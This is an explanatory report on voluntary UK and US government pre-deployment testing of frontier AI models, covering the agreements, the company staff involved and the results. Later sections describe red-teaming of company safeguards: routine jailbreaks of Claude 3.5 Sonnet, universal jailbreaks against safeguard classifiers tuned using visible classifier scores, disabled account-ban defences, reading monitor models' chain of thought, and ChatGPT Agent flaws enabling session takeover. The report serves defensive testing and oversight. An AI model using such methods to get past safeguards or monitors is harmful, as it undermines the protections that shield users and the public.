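# The AI company staff who arranged government testing of frontier models in the UK and the US

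## What did the companies agree to, and with which governments?

Since 2023, several AI companies have let two government bodies, one British and one American, test their frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The testers have often had pre-deployment access, which means they could use a model before its public release. The arrangements are voluntary. They are based on a speech, a summit statement and a series of memoranda of understanding (MoUs), which are written agreements that set out how two parties will cooperate and usually have no legal force. The British government has published three of its MoUs with the companies in full. The US government seems to have published only summaries, so the American terms are harder to determine.

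### The two institutes and their names

Both bodies date from the first days of November 2023, when Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, the Washington think tank CSIS counted them among the summit's main tangible results. The British government built its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) out of a taskforce that had spent four months assembling a testing team. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government said the institute would test new models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

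In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would have a new team on criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had earlier invited grant applications on the societal questions it was now giving up. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the government announced in July 2026 that it would scrap the department, as MLex reported in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). It is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's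 *AI Security Institute* page.

The American body, which has had three names, began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025, as NIST records, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quoted him complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, though he also wanted commercial AI to stay secure. By November 2026, NIST's page for the body was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (CAISSI). President Trump had by then begun to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy*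 (2026) noted.

Microsoft gave the fullest explanation of why a company would show an unreleased product to a government when it signed with both institutes in May 2026. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company argued that it can run many tests alone, but that tests for national security risks need expertise which only government bodies have. The argument is reasonable. A company can record what its model produces when someone asks about a chemical weapon, but judging how much the answer would help an attacker may take knowledge that a state keeps secret. Microsoft also hoped that outside testing would build public trust in its products.

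The governments did not want to depend on the companies' own results. "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework," Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said at the close of the Bletchley summit. By 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), US officials had the more urgent aim of finding threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before a model was in wide use. They had just been alarmed by what Anthropic's Mythos model could do for hackers.

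### The promises of 2023

The first promise became public on 12 June 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in one sentence of his *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The access was to help Britain build better evaluations, which test what a model can do and what harm it might cause.

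The companies promised early or priority access to their models. Early access suggests a model that is not yet on the market, but priority access could mean only being first in line for one that is. On a literal reading, a company could have kept its word without ever showing the government an unreleased model. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) observed that it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share.

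More companies took part at Bletchley Park, but the commitments were no more detailed. On 2 November 2023 the UK government, as host, issued a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), which listed ten governments, the European Union and these companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All of them "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. They agreed that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment.

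Governments made most of the commitments in the statement. They planned to pay for public testing capacity, share results with other countries where a model would be deployed, and work towards common standards. The developers accepted responsibility for designing and carrying out safety tests, which they could do with their own staff. No company committed to handing over a specific model, by a specific date or in a specific form.

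In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called the outcome a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described it as non-binding, which is closer to the wording of the summit statement. The company chiefs' statements that day were warm but general. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked forward to working with the new institute, Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, and Brad Smith of Microsoft said he was committed to supporting it. None of them mentioned access to an unreleased model, and no company seems to have published a more detailed commitment alongside the summit statement.

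### The American memoranda of August 2024

The UK and US institutes made an agreement with each other before any company signed with the US institute. MeriTalk dates the agreement to April 2024. The institutes would test advanced models jointly, exchange staff and research findings, and, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, "share model access". From then on, a company dealing with one institute had to take the other into account.

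On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced separate MoUs with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry and summarised three elements.

The first is access. Each MoU "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive major new models from the company "prior to and following their public release". This is much firmer than "early or priority access" because it specifies access before release and also covers the period afterwards, when a company may change a model or users may find new ways to misuse it. But a framework for receiving access does not quite oblige the company to provide it, and NIST did not explain which models count as major, how many days the testers would have, or whether they would work with a finished model or an earlier version.

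The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to mitigate those risks. Including mitigation matters because an institute that only measured the risks would leave the companies to reduce them on their own.

Finally, US AISI planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration" with UK AISI, so the British institute had a role in an American agreement it had not signed. NIST did not mention any duty for OpenAI or Anthropic to act on the feedback, or any power for US AISI to delay a release.

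In a post on X, Altman welcomed the agreement for "pre-release testing of our future models" and added that "it's important that this happens at the national level". SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reproduced the post. NIST linked the evaluations to the voluntary commitments that AI developers had already made to the Biden administration, and did not state whether the MoUs had any legal force. The texts of the MoUs do not appear to be public, so everything known about their terms comes from the announcement and the signatories' own statements.

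### The British memoranda of 2025

The three British MoUs are available in full and mostly cover subjects other than model testing. DSIT signed all three, and each has "AI opportunities" in its title. Anthropic's came first, in February 2025, on the day the institute got its new name. The government credited it to a new Sovereign AI unit and hoped to sign similar deals with other companies. OpenAI followed in July and Google DeepMind in December. The table draws on the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025).

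| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and security | Continued research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks, and work to mitigate them | Possible growth of the UK AISI partnership, including a new programme for sharing technical information | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for UK AISI, joint research, exchange of information, work on cyber defence |
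| Public services | Better online access to government information and services | Uses across government, possibly in justice, defence and education technology | Possible "Gemini for Government" offer; a version of the Gemini model for England's national curriculum |
| Science, investment and infrastructure | Scientific uses, support for start-ups, secure supply chains, economic data | Routes to new infrastructure, possibly including a role in the government's AI Growth Zones | Priority access to scientific models, support for automated laboratories, no financial commitments |
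| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

All three MoUs are voluntary and not legally binding. The share of the text about testing grew with each one. Anthropic's has a single clause on UK AISI. OpenAI's has a short section, most of it qualified by the words "may include". Google DeepMind's has a full section on security and preparedness, and is the only one that promises access to models. It promises "priority" access, the weaker of the two terms in the 2023 formula, and does not mention access before release. Google DeepMind also agreed to exchange information on signs that AI progress is speeding up, on economic effects and on emerging security risks.

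Both MoUs refer to an existing partnership between the company and UK AISI without restating its terms, so the lack of early-access terms in them doesn't mean the institute had no early access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. DSIT was negotiating about chatbots for citizens and sites for data centres, and it left testing to the existing arrangements.

Google DeepMind's separate arrangement is better documented. On 11 December 2025 the company and UK AISI announced a research MoU alongside the wider deal with DSIT. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute to test its most capable models since November 2023, and that the new MoU would extend the relationship from testing to more basic research. Google DeepMind would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two sides would publish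 together. One shared topic is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before its answer to catch signs of trouble. Another is the effect of AI on the economy and jobs, so the institute evidently still worked on some societal questions after changing its name. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists both topics, and Isaac and Larter add a third, on models that harm a user's wellbeing even while following instructions correctly.

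A government that hopes to buy a company's products or attract its investment may test its models less strictly. The drafters seem to have anticipated at least the procurement risk. Google DeepMind's MoU says that taking part will neither help nor hurt the company in any competitive process, and the other two MoUs have a shorter line about future procurement. Anthropic's deal was not exclusive, and Meyer found no financial terms in the announcement. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK, a project that Anthropic presents as building on the MoU. The British state was therefore a customer of a company whose models it was examining, though this is not evidence of softer testing.

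The Google DeepMind MoU should run until about the end of 2028, but by July 2026 the department that signed it was already due to be abolished.

### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the release from the Commerce Department's NIST, covers evaluation before a model is public, assessment after deployment, and research. It also describes the testing in more detail than NIST did in 2024. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, the measures (such as trained refusals and filters) that stop people from using a model for harm. This lets testers see what a model is able to do, including things it would normally refuse. Evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements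 support testing in classified environments. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased.

NIST said that companies "frequently" supply such a version, but not whether any agreement requires them to. The release also refers to "voluntary product improvements", so the companies apparently remained free to ignore the testers' findings. The texts of these agreements, like those from 2024, do not seem to be public.

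Microsoft signed with UK AISI at the same time. Its American agreement includes work on shared datasets and methods for adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke misuse and failure. The British agreement, which UK AISI also describes in *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, covers ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts.

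Meta was at Bletchley but is not among the five companies with announced agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that, with these signatures, every major US frontier lab was taking part in voluntary testing before release, which is true only if Meta is left out.

OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile accepted new terms. NIST wrote that the earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In these statements, neither NIST nor the spokesperson said which clauses had changed.

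NIST's emphasis shifted between the two announcements, from safety research and ways to reduce risk in 2024 to national security and giving the government a clear view of "the state of international AI competition" in 2026. Only the 2026 announcement mentions classified testing and evaluators from other agencies, though the 2024 MoUs may have allowed for both.

The 2026 release also omits UK AISI's role in giving feedback. I wouldn't read much into that, since a release about three new signatories need not list every older term, and the governments had maintained the link between the institutes elsewhere. In their 2025 technology deal, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the two countries promised to advance the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI and to improve their understanding of the most advanced models. NIST also lists joint work by the two institutes among its news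 from summer 2026. The parties' publications don't make clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic still receive feedback from both institutes together, as planned in the 2024 MoUs.

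## Who at the companies arranged the access?

The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the British MoUs. A testing arrangement also needs policy staff to deal with officials, a manager to handle the testers' daily access, and researchers and engineers to work with the testers. The companies have named some of their policy staff but hardly any of the managers and engineers. There seems to be no public record of who signed the American agreements for the companies, or who negotiated the agreements in either country.

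### What the work involves

The most detailed description of the work is Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Technical Policy Lead, Government & Third-Party Safety Partnerships*, who would manage the company's dealings with CAISI, UK AISI and private testing organisations. Anthropic invited applications until 5 January 2026. The salary was $230,000 to $265,000, and the job could be based in San Francisco, Washington or London.

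The new hire would be the "primary operational point of contact" for both institutes. The hire would decide which requests from outside testers deserved Anthropic's time, and would run the resulting projects: tests of a model before and after release, tests of its safeguards, and research on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend). They would also manage the testers' technical access and keep it within the terms of each agreement.

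Much of the hire's job would be to coordinate Anthropic's policy, legal and communications staff with three technical teams: Alignment, Safeguards and the Frontier Red Team, which explores the limits of what the company's models can do. If a tester wanted a model with its safeguards switched off, for example, several of these teams would probably have a say. Anthropic also wanted the outside results to help its own safety staff, for instance with safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

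The hire would "support Legal in negotiating and maintaining" the MoUs, so by late 2025 Anthropic's lawyers apparently led on the wording, with the partnerships manager helping. That may not have been true in August 2024, when the company signed its first American MoU and had less of a routine to follow.

The post was in the International Policy team, but Anthropic wanted someone technical enough to discuss evaluation methods with the people running the evaluations. It also wanted direct experience of government or third-party safety organisations, such as CAISI, UK AISI and the private evaluators METR and Apollo Research. Anthropic does not seem to have announced who it hired.

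### Anthropic

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy at the time, spoke for the company when it signed with US AISI in August 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* quotes him as saying that the institute would use its expertise to "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". According to SC Media, he wrote on X that he looked forward to a pre-deployment test of Anthropic's next model and that it was "amazing to see governments stand up safety institutes". The British government had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with the Americans.

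Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the British MoU with Peter Kyle on 13 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Michael Sellitto would be an obvious person to handle talks with governments, but no public source seems to connect him with a particular testing agreement. He is Head of Global Affairs at Anthropic, according to *Michael Sellitto*, a profile published by CNAS, a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct fellow. He worked on cybersecurity policy at the White House from 2015 to 2018 and was then founding deputy director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

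Anthropic reorganized these responsibilities in March 2026. Clark became Head of Public Benefit and took charge of a new research body, the Anthropic Institute, which absorbed the Frontier Red Team. Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, became Head of Public Policy. Anthropic did not mention CAISI or UK AISI when it announced the changes, so it is unclear whether Clark, Heck or someone else was responsible for working with them after that.

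The technical staff have mostly stayed anonymous. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes frequent technical discussions with the testers and daily communication during critical phases. The company thanks the technical teams at both institutes but names none of its own people.

Three names became public in June 2026, after the government imposed export controls and Anthropic took its Mythos and Fable models offline. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the Treasury secretary that users could jailbreak the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, then planned to meet Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini. The article called them senior tech staffers but did not report whether CAISI would take part in the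 meeting.

Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable. Officials complained that the company had not taken their concerns seriously, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides "just speak in different languages". Anthropic's technical staff had by then worked with CAISI and its predecessor for well over a year, but this evidently did not make up for bad relations at the political level.

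Anthropic soon hired two senior people to deal with governments. One was Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who became its first chief global affairs officer in August 2026. He reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and manages relations with the US government, according to TNW's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. He had been a trustee of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust since January, and Anthropic announced that he left it to take the job.

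In September Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the British prime minister, became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs. In an online announcement quoted by The Stack, he said he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America. That would include Britain, though not necessarily the details of model testing. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to UK AISI. The company had not publicly explained the decision, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It is not known who made the decision.

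### OpenAI

Sam Altman welcomed the American agreement in 2024, and OpenAI (2025) announced that he had signed the British MoU with Kyle in July 2025. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, was the other executive who publicly supported the American agreement. He thought it important for setting a global framework for AI safety, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI and Anthropic sign AI safety deals with US government*. Neither man's statement shows who worked out the terms.

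By 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was making more of the company's public statements about testing. On 5 May, the day CAISI announced its three new agreements, he wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had given the US government early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing. Rozen reported the post for Reuters in *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*. Lehane's post is more informative than most executives' statements about testing because he named the model that the government received early.

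Four months later, Lehane wanted to replace the voluntary system he had been publicising. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argued that AI which speeds up AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including common testing and independent assessment, for only the few laboratories building the most capable systems. He promised that OpenAI would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards in the meantime.

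Sasha Baker, head of national security policy, also deals with government departments, but her documented work concerns their access to OpenAI's products as users, not as testers. She and Lehane spoke at a Washington event where OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, to about 50 federal cyber defence staff who were prospective users. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, Baker wanted to help departments choose the most important uses and to set up ways of sharing information about threats. She also signed the introduction to OpenAI's plan for getting defensive cybersecurity tools to people who need them.

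Of the named OpenAI employees, Lama Ahmad had the job most like the one in Anthropic's advertisement. In March 2024 she was on the policy research team and led the company's work on external assessments, according to OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024). This work included third-party assessment and auditing, a programme that gave outside researchers access to models, and red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness.

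Ahmad called red-teaming a "full stack policy challenge" because it needed several teams and types of expertise, and had to continue throughout a model's development. She found automated attacks increasingly useful but thought human experts were still needed for subtler risks. Government testers would fit easily into a programme like hers. But she gave the talk five months before OpenAI signed with US AISI, and the public record does not make clear whether she later managed that relationship.

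OpenAI has described its technical staff's work in more detail, though without naming them. They met with UK AISI's testers about once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They also built special configurations of the company's systems in response to what the testers had found. OpenAI did not say who scheduled the meetings, approved the access or got engineers to do the extra work.

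### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta

At Google DeepMind, chief executive Demis Hassabis signed the December 2025 MoU with Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, according to the UK government. William Isaac and Owen Larter announced the research MoU with UK AISI. Isaac is a principal scientist, according to GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

Larter also co-wrote the company's post on the wider deal, *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which has only a short passage on UK AISI. His is the only name on both posts, so he is the employee most visibly connected with the British arrangements. He may well have helped to negotiate them, but a byline is weak evidence of that. Google DeepMind does not seem to have named anyone in connection with its American agreement of May 2026.

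Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, spoke for the company about its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quoted her saying that well-constructed tests "help us understand whether our systems are working as intended". The same words appear in Microsoft's announcement, which names no signatory or negotiator. Microsoft wrote there that the American project would build on research by its AI Red Team, so members of that team are likely among the technical staff involved.

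No one at xAI seems to have been publicly named in connection with the access, whether as a signatory, a spokesperson or a manager. Meta has no announced agreement, and no one there is documented as having helped arrange one.

### Staff who moved between the companies and the institutes

Some people on the government side had worked for the companies. Jade Leung was governance lead at OpenAI until 2023, when she left to become chief technology officer of the new UK AISI. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser and began splitting her time between the two jobs, according to Civil Service World's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. When UK AISI was testing OpenAI's safeguards that summer, one of its most senior staff was a former OpenAI employee.

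Geoffrey Irving was a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, and had earlier spent two years at OpenAI, when UK AISI announced him as its research director in early 2024. He later became the institute's chief scientist. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI some years before, the head of AI safety at US AISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

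The British government defended such appointments by citing the expertise they brought. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told UKTN (2024) that Britain could lead on AI safety only by attracting "the world's top AI safety talent", and praised what Irving had learned at Google DeepMind. Irving encouraged other technical people to follow him, and argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination was important and had too few people working on it.

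Governments had good reason to hire from the companies. In 2023 few people outside the companies had worked on a frontier model, and a government that refused to hire from them would have struggled to build a testing team. The wider field is also small. Leung helped to found GovAI, which still lists her as an affiliate. It also lists Isaac and GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, who is now a senior director at Google DeepMind.

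People have also moved from government to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, oversaw its agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before she left in February 2025, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. She is now Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Her title suggests that she works on socially useful applications of AI rather than on testing. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job influenced the Anthropic agreement.

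Clifford's move to Anthropic attracted much more criticism. He had helped to build the taskforce that became UK AISI, and he joined the institute's advisory board in November 2023, according to the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025). But the dispute was about his role as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk science that pays for a licence to use Anthropic's technology. He at first planned to do both jobs.

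Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called Clifford's roles at both ARIA and Anthropic a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's 2026 letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance*. A government department had already reviewed the overlap and accepted it with safeguards. Five days after joining Anthropic, Clifford nonetheless announced that he would leave ARIA. According to TNW's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, Anthropic said he had taken no part in its commercial discussions with ARIA, and nobody had accused him of impropriety.

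Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, raised an objection that applies more directly to model testing. He warned that people who join a private company soon after leaving government, taking detailed knowledge of AI policy with them, can make it harder for the state to argue for caution later. Someone from a testing institute might know which tests the institute has trouble running, or what its officials would accept in a negotiation.

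Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister announced the companies' first promises of access, has also become an adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* described his dealings with the company while in office as limited and found no suggestion that he had acted in expectation of the job.

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was the US government's choice for director of CAISI in April 2026, but he may have lost the post because he had worked at Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign once the White House realised he had worked there. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), however, quotes a Commerce Department official as saying that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was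 still being onboarded. The department instead chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official who had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation.

If the Post is right, the White House treated experience at a leading AI company as a reason to reject someone whose agency would test that company's models. I doubt impartial testing was the only concern, because the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time.

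Anthropic's advertisement suggests the conflict will persist. It sought people with experience of CAISI or UK AISI, so testers at either institute can reasonably see the companies as future employers. An institute could keep former company employees away from tests of their old employer's models, but those tests would then lose the people who know the models best. A rule for testers who hope to work for a company one day would be harder to write.

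## What access did the testers get, and what came of it?

### The joint tests of 2024

UK AISI and US AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, before its release on 22 October. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they had the model for a "limited period" and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. They then did the same with OpenAI's o1, which was released on 5 December and is the subject of NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. NIST did not disclose how many days the testers had in either case.

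Both exercises covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet test also covered safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. Some were question sets, and others were agent tasks, in which the model uses software tools to work through a problem step by step. Experts also watched the models work. For o1, US AISI brought in specialists from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies.

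The institutes ran the same tests on models that were already available, because a score means little by itself. If a new model does no better than its rivals, its release probably adds little risk. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and compared o1 with all four.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
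|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US AISI: improving a machine-learning model (100% is the best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model was far ahead of the others, and NIST warned that the smaller differences might be within the margin of error. The clearest advance was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model had.

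The institutes compared o1 with the same four models they had scored in the Sonnet exercise, but the two sets of results were inconsistent. The best of the four solved 36% of UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks in the first exercise and 46% in the second. On the American machine-learning test, the best score among them fell from 57% to 49%. NIST gave no reason for these changes in its overviews. Perhaps the testers had changed the software that lets a model use tools. They did adapt it for o1, because the version they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and NIST conceded that a better-optimised version might have scored higher. The percentages therefore partly depend on how well the testers could operate a model in the time they had.

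The biology results came only from US AISI because UK AISI chose not to publish its own. On most sets of multiple-choice research questions, Sonnet did much worse than human experts. With access to bioinformatics tools, it sometimes outperformed them.

US AISI got past Sonnet's safeguards with most of the publicly available jailbreaks it tried, and UK AISI found that it could "routinely" do the same with a mixture of public and private ones. NIST added that earlier research had found other companies' models to be similarly vulnerable, but did not mention any change that Anthropic made in response.

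The capability scores are now only of historical interest. In December 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network) that UK AISI had built.

### Deeper access in 2025

By the summer of 2025, much of the testers' work with Anthropic and OpenAI was on safeguards, and both companies described it on 12 September 2025. Anthropic wrote that its work with the institutes had started as consultations and grown into continuing tests at several stages of a model's development. The testers mainly targeted a set of classifiers, separate models that check Claude's inputs and outputs for harmful content. They attacked several versions of this system, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

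According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), UK AISI had been trying to break OpenAI's protections against biological misuse since May. These included the safeguards in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI, the renamed American institute, looked for more conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

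Both companies let testers try prototypes of their safeguards. The timing matters because engineers can still redesign a prototype. Once a product has millions of users, they are more likely to patch individual flaws than redesign the safeguards.

Both companies also supplied helpful-only models, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals could not hide what information the models could provide. Testers can also compare these models' answers with those obtained through a jailbreak, which may be too garbled to help anyone. Anthropic provided versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could start with an easy target and work up to the fully protected one. Helpful-only models are dangerous if they leak. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company normally gives outside testers models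 intended for the public, and provides helpful-only ones under strict security when a test requires them.

The testers also received internal documents. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests. OpenAI shared its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. Testers need such rules to know what counts as a failure. NIST pointed out in 2024 that the definition of a harmful request is often subjective and varies between companies. The design documents save time because testers can go straight to the parts most likely to break.

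Anthropic let the government testers see its classifiers' scores during testing. An ordinary attacker usually learns only whether an attempt worked, but the testers could see how close a failed attempt had come and adjust the next one. OpenAI let UK AISI read the chain of thought of the models it uses as safety monitors, which can show why a monitor missed something.

OpenAI also switched off some of its defences during the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. When every defence is running, the outer layers may stop testers from reaching the inner ones, and a weakness in those would stay hidden until someone got past the outer layers.

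With this much help, UK AISI was no longer in the position of a real attacker. OpenAI itself wrote that malicious users would find some of the failures much harder to discover, which is a fair point but also a convenient one for the company. Such tests are good for finding weaknesses to repair, but they can't show how often an outsider would succeed.

### What the testers found

The government testers found ways to get harmful requests past both companies' filters. They also found two flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of a ChatGPT Agent session.

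CAISI found the two ChatGPT Agent flaws in July 2025 and at first thought that attackers could not use them. After more analysis, it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI's account suggests that CAISI used that access mainly to learn how the system worked and found the flaws after the product was public.

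UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to the rest by training its classifiers further. UK AISI then attacked the new version. Some of its attacks were universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, and OpenAI used a set of these to measure whether its monitors were improving.

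One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards because the company concluded that a patch would leave the same type of weakness in place. This is probably the most substantial change either company attributed to the institutes. Anthropic had patched some other weaknesses and was still working on at least one when it published its account. It also credited the testers with questioning its plans for monitoring models after release and the evidence behind its assumptions about threats.

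Nearly all of this comes from the companies, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. Neither published before-and-after measurements, such as the share of attacks its safeguards blocked. The best outside judgement is UK AISI's view that OpenAI's safeguards were "substantially strengthened", which OpenAI published in its own post. UK AISI reportedly found that, by the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings along the way that a real attacker would probably have been banned.

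The institutes' own statements are brief. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given the institute in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but referred readers to the companies' posts for the results. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also referred readers to those posts, and credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". Both institutes thus endorsed the companies' accounts without publishing their own, although they had published their own scores in 2024, when they had less access.

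Some secrecy about safeguards is unavoidable because a full report would help attackers. Contracts might also limit what testers can publish. Private testers' agreements with OpenAI require the company's approval before publication and make the output of unreleased models confidential. OpenAI listed its work with CAISI and UK AISI separately, so it isn't clear whether government testers accepted similar terms.

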